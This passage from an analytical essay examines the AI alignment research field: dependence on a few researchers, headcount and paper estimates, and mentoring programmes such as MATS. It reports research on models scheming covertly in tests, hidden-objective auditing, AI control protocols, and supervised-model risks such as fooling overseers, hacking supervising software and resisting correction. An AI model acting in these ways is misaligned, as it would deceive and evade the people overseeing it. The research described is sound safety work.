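| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |

These are counts of papers, not people, and keyword searches are imprecise. Many of the papers in the second column are about improving commercial models, because learning from human feedback has become a standard part of training them. Still, neither line of research would stop if its originators left it. Interpretability also has many employers, including large AI companies and at least six start-ups that appeared in 2024.

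Agent foundations did not spread this way. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. It labeled 2,328 as AI safety papers, 27 of them on agent foundations. These counts understate the amount of agent foundations research, since its researchers often publish on forums instead, but the field is clearly small.

The same classification shows safety research spreading beyond the organisations that specialise in it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about 150 of 954 in 2026. Some links are easy to miss, so the true share is probably higher. Funding also comes from more sources. Until 2020, nearly all the grants in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* came from philanthropists, mainly Open Philanthropy, but governments have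 since added more than $300 million. Alignment research is therefore much closer to being self-sustaining, in Snodin and Kinniment's sense, than it was in 2020.

How much the field depends on a few people also varies with what counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026 by two people who work on AI safety, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions it named were the Alignment Research Center (which is pursuing an approach of Christiano's), a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. One reply estimated that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work, including those who study how to supervise capable models, how training generalises and what happens inside networks.

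The two sides disagree mainly about whether methods developed on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. If they will, hundreds of people are working on the problem and any one of them is probably replaceable. If not, the number of people who could make the needed discovery may be close to two or three, as in the first rows of the waiting-time table, where losing one person delays the discovery by years.

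### Whether anyone else could have written "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky did much to popularize the second and third premises in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that a core alignment researcher must be able to write the list from scratch, without prompting, and that reading it and agreeing with it is not enough. He had put off writing it for about five years, and nobody else had produced it in that time. He took this to mean that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that". He allowed that others might have had the knowledge but been unable to express it, though he doubted this. He also wrote that he had tried very hard to find someone to replace him.

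Several researchers disputed this in the comments. Evan Hubinger, who has written extensively on how trained models might deceive their developers, was confident that others had already written up every core technical idea in the list. He also named five more difficulties off the top of his head. One was that a model might hide its deceptive reasoning so well that nobody could verify its safety without access to its training process. Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to list more central difficulties. Another commenter had been planning a similar document, and their notes covered many of the same points.

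Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Another researcher had privately written down their disagreements with Yudkowsky before reading Christiano's, and found that the two lists overlapped a good deal. This is a small case of multiple discovery, although what the two researchers reached independently was criticism of "AGI Ruin" and not its contents.

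Nobody else had written the list, but this is weak evidence that nobody else could have. Most researchers have little reason to spend weeks compiling points already in print, especially when the person best known for making them might do it himself. Merton explained most singletons the same way. The list also uses Yudkowsky's own concepts and priorities, so even an able researcher who thinks he frames the problem wrongly would never write it. One critic made roughly this point and advised newcomers not to spend much time absorbing the list's ideas.

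The replies also have a weakness, because nearly everyone who could have written such a list in 2022 had read Yudkowsky and might not have noticed the problems without him. One commenter made a similar objection about Hubinger's best-known paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which analyses the danger that a trained system develops goals different from the ones it was trained on. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky saw the paper as a publishable version of an older idea that had circulated under the name "demons".

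Several people worried about advanced AI before Yudkowsky had any influence. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge published a widely read essay on superhuman AI in 1993. Yudkowsky has named Vinge, Eric Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec among those who drew his attention to the subject, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also became concerned about it early on.

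More than one person therefore had the basic worry, but no research field formed around it until Yudkowsky and a few others started one in the 2000s. One early participant recalls becoming worried about an AI takeover after reading a novel by Vinge in 1994, then going into cryptography because they assumed plenty of smarter people would work on AI. If many people reasoned like this, people willing to give up a career for the problem were scarcer than people who worried about it. That would make the second premise more plausible for the founding of the field than for most of its ideas.

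### Whether later entrants could have founded the field

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, divides the field's members into four waves. He lists eleven founders, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who set up the field's first institutions and developed its first ideas before about 2015. The "old guard", such as Christiano and Olah, joined or supported them in the same period. The "safety scalers", among whom Ngo counts himself, arrived between about 2015 and 2020, when the field became more professional and began trying to grow. The newcomers have joined since then.

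Ngo asks whether people in the last two waves could have founded the field and, if not, where the people capable of founding it are now. He says his most insightful conversations are still with those who were there from the start. He also warns that his account rests on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources", and that he may just be feeling pessimistic.

He offers several explanations. The founders may have benefited from the early years of blogging, when people with unusual ideas could find each other and improve each other's thinking in a way that is hard to repeat. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, later became a major source of recruits and may have attracted a different kind of person. The world may also produce fewer potential founders than it once did. A reader suggested that such people still exist, but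 that the field overlooks them or rewards them for thinking conventionally.

Another of Ngo's explanations is that people who create a framework can use it better than anyone else, so they seem brilliant to everyone who works inside it. Later researchers can only extend the framework, which looks less impressive, until its problems pile up and somebody creates a new one. If this is right, the puzzle largely disappears, because later entrants might be just as able as the founders but have had no comparable opportunity.

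The comparison is also unfair to the newcomers for two reasons that Ngo does not mention. The founders whom people still talk to and read are the successful members of a larger group, and they have had two decades or more to produce their best ideas, while anyone who joined in 2022 has had four years. In the careers that Sinatra and colleagues studied, a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they published, from first to last, so most of the newcomers' best work should still be ahead of them.

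Ngo's own classification counts against a simple version of the third premise. He places Christiano and Olah in the second wave. Christiano did much to start research on learning from human feedback, and Olah did the same for mechanistic interpretability. Ngo credits them and a few others with a "half-paradigm", an approach based on machine-learning experiments that has partly replaced the founders' more theoretical one. So people who joined early but were not founders have already given the field a new direction.

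Marius Hobbhahn, one of the newcomers Ngo names, co-founded Apollo Research in 2023. In December 2024 Apollo reported that five of six leading models schemed in its tests, meaning they covertly pursued a goal that conflicted with what their developers wanted. Many alignment researchers had predicted scheming, but there had been little evidence of it in real models. In September 2025, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Apollo and OpenAI published a training method that reduced covert actions about thirtyfold without eliminating them.

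"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", a 2025 Anthropic paper, also came from a team that mixed newer and more experienced researchers. Its first author, Samuel Marks, had moved to AI from pure mathematics only a few years earlier, while Hubinger, a senior author, had been in the field much longer. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other groups then tried to find the goal without being told what it was. Such mixed teams seem to be common. The mentoring programme MATS was the leading organisation behind 48 of the safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences, more than any other institution.

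Newcomers have also helped to start at least one line of work. AI control is the study of ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its output. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, set out the approach in a 2023 paper. The paper's first author, Ryan Greenblatt, had recently entered the field, while his coauthor Buck Shlegeris had worked at MIRI.

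The third premise is therefore false if it means that later entrants have produced nothing important. It could still be true in Ngo's narrower sense. The newcomers' best-known results mostly test or develop worries that earlier researchers had raised, and many of the newcomers worked with experienced mentors. Nobody knows how they would have done in 2000, when there was no field to join. But an existing field does not need to be founded again unless its current approach turns out to be badly wrong.

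### Two departures

Researchers have studied the sudden deaths and dismissals of scientists to learn how much other fields depend on a few people. The closest equivalents in alignment research are the break-up of a team at OpenAI and MIRI's withdrawal from technical work, both in 2024.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. The team's goal was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. One of its main subjects was scalable oversight, or helping people supervise work they cannot fully check. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike went to Anthropic to continue this kind of research, and Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

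Alignment research at OpenAI continued. In December 2024 the company introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and its joint work with Apollo followed the next year. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute published a paper on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that scalable oversight lost its main institutional backer, but researchers took up its goals again in other projects.

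None of this shows how much the break-up harmed alignment research. The team's leaders changed employers, so the field did not lose them. The team also lost its claim on a large amount of computing power at the same time, so we cannot separate the effect of losing people from that of losing resources. And the problems that contributed to the departures might have slowed the team's research even if Leike had stayed. He said publicly that products had taken priority over safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

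There is no good comparison group either. The number of AI safety papers more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so even if the number on scalable oversight had doubled, that would not show that the break-up did no harm. The subject's share would still have fallen by more than half, and with a single team there is no way to tell whether the break-up or the popularity of other subjects was the cause. Published papers also leave out any methods that companies keep to themselves.

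In 2024 MIRI officially moved from technical research to communications and policy. This might seem a better test, because its people mostly did not take the same research to another large organisation. Unlike the Superalignment team's work, agent foundations was not taken over by an institution of comparable standing. It continued on a small scale at Google DeepMind, in universities and among independent researchers.

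This fits the view that agent foundations depended on a few people, but this line of research had been declining for years before MIRI left. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records few events in it after 2021, and suggests that funders lost interest once it seemed likely that advanced AI would come from large neural networks, which the theory did not describe. MIRI's leaders had also come to doubt that technical research would succeed in time. Because the line was already falling behind the rest of the field, a difference-in-differences estimate would not work here either. The lack of successors could mean that nobody else could do the work, or that those who could had chosen to work on something else.

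## What growth has done to alignment research

While agent foundations shrank, the rest of alignment research grew quickly. Several experienced researchers think this growth has brought little progress on the problems that matter, and some think it has done harm. Different researchers complain that newcomers understand too little, take up too much of senior people's time, or choose the wrong problems. Evidence for one of these complaints seldom supports another.

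### How many people work on it

The most detailed public estimates of the field's size are by Stephen McAleese. They are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Technical work here includes alignment research, but also AI security and tests of what models can do. Non-technical work covers policy, governance and advocacy.

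McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, then guessed the number of FTEs at each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations, three of which had closed or stopped doing technical research. This method leaves out people who do alignment research outside the listed organisations, such as many university researchers and several groups in China. It also seems to undercount some organisations on the list. McAleese estimated 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind and 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, while readers estimated more than 40 and about 18. Some non-technical figures look too high. A member of one Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on risks from advanced AI.

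The total depends even more on what counts as alignment research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on "iterative alignment", adjusting a model until its outputs are closer to what its developers want. Most of these people prepare models for release at AI companies. McAleese counted only about 90 people at the large AI companies, so including all the iterative alignment staff would add at least 400 to the technical total. By a narrower standard, the companies employ few safety researchers. Arb Research puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

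The growth rate is uncertain too. McAleese's two technical totals imply growth of 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from organisations that the earlier list missed. A curve fitted to the 2025 list gives 21%. That is probably too low, because McAleese assumed every organisation had always had its present staff, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The list implies about 50 people in 2015, but someone who was in the field then remembers at most 30. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 would be about 35% a year.

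The *Methodology* of Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also puts growth at around 20% a year. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 720 technical FTEs in 2026. A review of the job market in April 2026 estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, three or four times the technical workforce that McAleese counted. Many of them will not find jobs in the field.

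The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the staff of safety organisations. According to *Whose Safety?*, the number of safety papers at the conferences it examined grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025. If staff at safety organisations grew by only a quarter or a third each year, many of the new authors must work elsewhere, mostly in universities and ordinary company laboratories. The complaints about growth are mainly about people who join the community of safety organisations, who may be a minority of those now writing safety papers.

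### Less informed newcomers and busier seniors

In 2022 Kat Woods, who ran a non-profit called Nonlinear, argued that slow progress was no reason for despair because so few people had tried. She estimated that there were about 150 full-time technical researchers, half of McAleese's estimate for the same year, and thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands of people working for several decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument the next year, comparing 300 safety researchers with the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021.

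A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had interviewed top alignment researchers disagreed with Woods. The researchers often complained that their research environment had got worse as people with less context joined. Many of those with the best chance of making progress were busy dealing with newcomers. The commenter also thought that large groups push their members to conform, and that 10,000 people with a confused idea of the problem would end up optimising for something easy to measure. The commenter's example was cognitive psychology, where researchers had chased statistical significance and, in the commenter's view, learned less than Daniel Kahneman did alone. Woods replied that more people would try more approaches, and that 150 people was very unlikely to be the ideal number.

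The interviews are weak evidence of how common the problem was. The commenter did not say how many people had complained, and acknowledged that not everyone did. Newcomers plausibly take up a lot of senior people's time, since the 2026 review of the job market found that the field has many junior researchers and too few people who can supervise them. But nobody seems to have measured how much research the field has lost as a result.

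The commenter also said that the number of promising new research agendas had fallen over the previous five years, and that almost all existing ones were at least five years old. Since then, AI control and emergent misalignment have become agendas of their own. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The 2025 edition of Arb Research's review added sections on groups of interacting AI systems and on training a model's character, among other subjects. The number of links in the review rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, although Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety attributes part of this to a more thorough search. So growth did not stop people from starting new agendas, though the commenter might not find them promising.

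Whether newcomers have become weaker depends on the measure. Simon Lermen, who twice took part in the mentoring programme MATS, reports that its participants have improved greatly by mentors' ratings, scores on a coding test and the programme's acceptance rate. The acceptance rate is poor evidence, because it also falls when more weak candidates apply. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that half of the participants could not really explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten human survival. Lermen thinks this is "somewhat true" and recalls that few people in either of his cohorts were strongly concerned about that risk.

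These reports are compatible, since the programme may be selecting better programmers who know less about why the field exists. That ignorance may not matter much for someone testing a method on current models, but it matters more for someone who has to choose what to test.

### Whether researchers build on each other's work

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He wrote that when someone with the vision to lead research arrives, they start in a new direction. In his view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes do not help each other, and adding John Wentworth, an independent researcher with his own theory of how minds form concepts, does not speed up either of them. Soares thought assistants and colleagues might make a lead researcher about twice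 as fast. He had tried several ways of getting lead researchers to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

Soares considered this a normal way for a field to begin, but he worried about how long it would make the work take. He gave a toy model in which every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so adding leaders would save no time. A reader pointed out that adding leaders does save time if the 30 years are only an average. With *n* independent approaches whose waiting times are random in the same way as in the earlier model of discovery, the first success comes after 30/*n* years on average. This is as fast as if everyone had worked efficiently on one project.

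The truth could lie in between. Another reader suggested that each approach might need some minimum time, however many others people try. Suppose the minimum is 10 years, followed by a random wait that averages 20. The first success then takes 10 + 20/*n* years on average:

| Independent approaches | Exactly 30 years each | Random wait averaging 30 years | 10 years plus a random wait averaging 20 |
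|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 4 months | 10.2 years |

In the last column, the first few extra approaches help a great deal, and later ones help very little. All three columns assume that every approach eventually works. If each has only a 10% chance of working, ten independent approaches give a 65% chance that at least one does, and thirty give 96%. People who refuse to join an existing programme can therefore be useful because their work does not build on anyone else's. This benefit disappears if their approaches all share the same mistake.

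Soares's examples are mostly theorists, each with a different idea of what the problem is. Researchers who run experiments on the same kind of model can use each other's results more easily. For example, a small group reported emergent misalignment in early 2025, and by the end of November, Arb Research's review listed 17 pieces of work on it, including an OpenAI paper that traced the effect to particular features inside the model.

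Some experiments need many people. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists 35 authors for "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden goal and three succeeded. One person could not have run this test, because whoever trained the model would already know the goal. The experiment needed separate groups and people who could build the auditors' tools, but most of them did not need to be exceptional theorists.

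Soares is therefore probably right about theoretical work, where each new leader has tended to start a separate programme. He is wrong if his claim covers the whole field as it is now, because researchers do extend each other's experiments. But this does not show that those experiments will together produce a way to align systems much more capable than people, which was the goal he had in mind.

### A field that reviews itself

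Critics also say that alignment researchers pay too little attention to outsiders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many publish their findings first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

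This could damage research in several ways. Natural language processing researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare research on scheming with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers who wanted the apes to succeed read too much into the animals' behavior. They note that a small, tight-knit group of frequent coauthors has written most of the papers that report scheming, and that its members already expected very powerful AI soon.

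Alignment researchers also share funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also the main funder of Transformer.) Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes much of the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

Defenders reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Review in machine learning can also be poor, because the work is unpaid and some reviewers have a chatbot do it. Most machine-learning researchers already post their papers online before review. These are good reasons to publish a result immediately, but they aren't reasons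 to skip submitting it to a conference afterwards.

Alignment research as a whole is less cut off than this criticism suggests. *Whose Safety?* found 2,182 safety papers at ten peer-reviewed conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nearly all appeared at the general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where safety's share of accepted papers rose to 6.4% in 2025. Safety researchers may not be unusually clannish either. In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data, 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, compared with 68.2% for AI ethics.

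The criticism fits some subjects much better than others. Only 14 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, and two were mainly about AI control, so most work on these subjects has not gone through review at these conferences. An outside reviewer would be especially useful for research on scheming, where critics worry most that researchers see what they expect to see.

Internal review at AI companies can also distort what gets published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. Neither larger safety teams nor faster journals would solve this problem.

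### Easy problems and important ones

In December 2024 Wentworth argued in a postmortem of the field that most of its members work on problems because they are tractable, not because they matter. He compared them to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Someone who takes on the hardest part of alignment may have nothing to show for a year or more, and may give up or run out of money. Someone who picks an easier problem gets results, which bring funding, a reputation and students who work on the same kind of problem. The easier work then spreads even if everyone wants to solve the harder problem.

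This differs from dilution, because it would happen even if the newcomers were as able as the founders. It also differs from Soares's complaint, because people who all choose the easier problems may still build on each other's work well.

The spread of people and papers gives a rough test. The table below adds up the organisations in McAleese's 2025 list by their main subject and compares them with the papers in *Whose Safety?*:

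| Main subject | Share of technical FTEs, 2025 | Share of safety papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20% | 35% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or scheming | 16% | 1% |
| AI control | 2% | 0.1% |
| Agent foundations | 1% | 2% |

The shares of people are crude because McAleese gave each organisation a single subject, so all 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability. Even so, the second row shows how misleading conference papers can be as a guide to what people in the field work on. METR, Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute employ about 100 of the people on the list, but very little of this kind of testing appears at conferences. *Whose Safety?* says that the catastrophic risks that motivate the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers. That claim is too strong, because the study puts each paper under one heading, and a method for detecting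 deception inside a network would probably count as interpretability.

Agent foundations is very small by both measures, which supports Wentworth's description. Much of the other research does aim at difficulties that theorists consider central, however. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) takes a list of thirteen such difficulties and estimates how many research agendas, out of about 70, would help with each if they succeeded:

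| Difficulty | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to seek resources and preserve itself | 8 |
| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
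| A plan that prevents catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The other six difficulties on the list have between one and eight agendas each. Attention is uneven, but several of the hardest-sounding problems get plenty. These figures count agendas, not people, so an agenda with one researcher counts as much as iterative alignment, which has 500 or more. They also describe what an agenda would achieve if it worked. Wentworth could reply that studying how a current chatbot fools its users is a tractable substitute for studying how a superintelligence would do it.

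In *Expert Survey* (2025), eight of the ten highest-ranked research approaches were about preparing for sudden advances in harmful abilities, and six of those eight concerned better tests for such abilities. This suggests that specialists do not think the field has put too many people into testing, but it does not settle the question. The ranking reflects tractability as well as importance, so a vital problem that nobody knows how to attack would rank lower. Wentworth says the field neglects problems of this kind.

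The main reply to Wentworth is that researchers get feedback when they work on tractable problems. An experiment can show that a researcher is wrong, as in the rest of machine learning, so bad ideas do not last long even if many people enter the field. For example, sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, were very popular in mechanistic interpretability. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team tried them on practical tasks, got disappointing results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Other researchers were slower to move on, and Arb Research's review lists 44 pieces of work on this family of methods from that year.

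Feedback also selects only for what it measures. About 94% of the safety papers covered in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated metrics, which let a newcomer quickly see whether a method scores well. If a good score on today's models is weak evidence that a method will work on much more capable ones, the same metrics would lead a growing field in the wrong direction, as the commenter who argued with Woods feared.

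Another criticism is that tractable alignment work has made AI more dangerous. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the last decade, and that a "pragmatic" approach to alignment helped the three leading companies to advance in the name of safety. Learning from human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful, supports the first claim. How much harm that did depends on how soon the companies would have found such a method anyway. They would probably have done so within a few years.

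Aschenbrenner was also pessimistic about the state of the field, but he thought that aligning superhuman systems was a machine-learning problem that people could study scientifically as models improved. If he is right, the 398 conference papers on alignment training are at least the right kind of work, and adding more people should help. In Wentworth's view, most of those papers are about a different problem, and the 37 papers on agent foundations are closer to the one that matters. Counting people and papers can confirm that the field has chosen work that gives quick feedback. Whether that was a mistake depends on how well today's methods carry over to much more capable models.

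## Ways of enlarging the field and the evidence for each

A funder who wants more good alignment research could hire established scientists from other fields, train many juniors, back people who want to lead new groups, or pay outsiders to pursue rival approaches. Hiring established scientists makes sense if whatever made someone a star in physics or economics carries over to alignment. Training juniors makes sense if the field mainly needs competent people, or if a few stars will emerge once enough people try. Backing new group leaders makes sense if the people in shortest supply are those who can lead and supervise others. Paying outsiders makes sense if the field's present stars may be wrong about what is worth doing.

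### Hiring established scientists

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky wrote that funders "cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" and count on getting good alignment research. He called them legible because they work in fields where everyone can quickly see whether a result is good, and they might do worse where feedback is slow. He also argued that they chose fields where their talent would show, even if it was needed more elsewhere. He thinks alignment takes an ability to notice deadly problems unprompted, and that this ability is so rare that any given genius probably lacks it. He added that neither the geniuses nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad.

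Delbrück's career supports the point about feedback, since he did much better with quick phage experiments than with a slow fungus. On the other hand, established scientists from other areas wrote many of the highly cited papers that appeared in biomedical subfields after a star died. But they had moved only between neighboring areas that share methods and standards.

The argument from rarity depends partly on the price, but mostly on whether anyone can judge the results. Suppose one leading scientist in 50 has the ability that Yudkowsky describes. Hiring 50 of them at $5 million each would cost $250 million and yield one such person on average. That might be worth paying if the field could recognise that person's work. If it can't, the other 49 will attract students and funding too, and their students may learn the wrong lessons.

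Yudkowsky thinks that talent for alignment also exists outside the field. He concedes that very able people have a better chance than a random person of making core contributions, especially if they are in their twenties, interested and well read in the subject. He writes that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress.

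The people who have moved so far don't settle the matter. Samuel Marks came from pure mathematics, but he moved early in his career, which fits the concession. Yoshua Bengio was already famous when he turned to AI safety and founded the non-profit LawZero, but he came from deep learning, the nearest field.

The Alignment Project may eventually provide a better test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. For comparison, Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. They went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition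 to safeguard AI development*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so funding at this level attracted plenty of interest. Two of the grantees are the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Their project models how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and what designers could gain by making it forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

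The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, far below Yudkowsky's $5 million, because they pay for a project and leave the scientist in their old post. The risk is that grantees will apply the tools they already have to whatever part of the problem those tools fit. To reduce this risk, AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants work out how their project would make AI safer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. This help takes up the time of senior researchers, who are already in high demand.

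The projects are less than a year old, so it is too soon to judge whether the newcomers have found important problems. It is also unclear how many of them will stay. AISI had promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026 but later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. A professor can work on alignment for the length of one grant at little risk, but would want more certainty about funding before moving a whole laboratory into the field.

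### Training juniors under a few mentors

Training programmes avoid part of Yudkowsky's objection, because a mentor who knows the field chooses or shapes the project. The mentor's time then limits how many people a programme can train. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, each fellow should expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and one mentor also holds a two-hour group meeting. On that schedule, a mentor with five fellows would spend at least seven hours a week in meetings, plus time reading drafts and answering messages. Even so, Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability, has supervised about 60 MATS participants.

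A simple model shows how this limits growth. Suppose each senior researcher trains *c* juniors a year, a share *f* of those juniors can supervise others five years later, and no seniors leave. In the long run the number of seniors then grows each year at the rate *g* that satisfies

*g*(1 + *g*)⁵ = *cf*.

If each senior trains two juniors a year and one in ten of them becomes a supervisor, *cf* is 0.2 and the number of seniors grows by about 12% a year. Training four juniors a year instead raises growth to about 18%, if the quality of training doesn't suffer. Doubling the share who become supervisors has the same effect. A programme that keeps its most promising fellows for longer may therefore do more for growth than one that admits more fellows. MATS does some of this by offering extensions of six to twelve months, and it has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied.

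Even so, the programmes have grown quickly. MATS took 77 participants under 38 mentors in winter 2024–25 and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It then moved from two cohorts a year to three, a change it announced that spring. Its recruitment page, *Program Talent Manager*, gives a target of at least 100 fellows and 50 mentors per cohort. The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the company's researchers supervise newcomers for four months, began with a plan for 10 to 15 people. By late 2026 Anthropic counted more than 200 participants since early 2025. Some may not have worked on safety, because *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the programme now has five branches, including machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning.

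MATS had plenty of volunteer mentors but fewer highly rated ones with time to spare. For the Winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to supervise a total of 223 participants, when MATS expected to have 80 places. For the next summer, 115 people applied. Twelve advisers rated the winter applicants from 1 to 10, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep a variety of research. It still fell three short of its 80 places, partly because some of the chosen mentors took fewer participants than MATS had offered them.

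The shortage of supervisors is worse after the fellowship ends. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a lack of senior people to supervise new staff, even where money was available. Supervising a fellow for twelve weeks is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years, which may be why fellowships have grown faster than jobs. Many teams respond by hiring only people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Like arXiv's rule that an established author must vouch for a newcomer, this favours people with connections. Experienced professionals also struggle to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years in technology, policy, law and similar work called it their most complicated career change.

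#### What became of the participants

The published outcomes look good. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 participants now work on AI alignment, transparency or security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 publications. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full time. In Anthropic's much smaller first cohort, more than 80% produced papers. The lower publication rate since then could mean that expansion has reduced quality, but recent fellows have also had less time to publish.

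None of these figures has a comparison group. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for Summer 2026. Anyone chosen from so many applicants would have had good prospects without MATS.

In the same selection process, MATS put about 63 further applicants on a waiting list. Comparing their careers with those of the lowest-ranked people admitted would show roughly what the programme adds, much as the Dutch study did for research grants. People just above and below the cutoff are probably much alike, because applications predict performance poorly. In three cohorts, the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. (These figures cover only people who were admitted, which makes any predictor look weaker.) Some people on the waiting list will join other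 programmes, so the comparison would measure how much better MATS is than the next best option, which is what a funder choosing between programmes needs to know.

The analysis also casts doubt on the claim that participants have improved. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them, so rising scores are weak evidence that participants have become better researchers. The flat ratings are not conclusive either, since mentors may expect more of each new cohort.

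In a MATS survey of 123 former participants, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do. A better CV or reference may help employers find the right person, but otherwise it only affects which of several similar candidates gets a job. The survey was voluntary, and more successful participants were probably more likely to respond.

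#### Which researchers teams want

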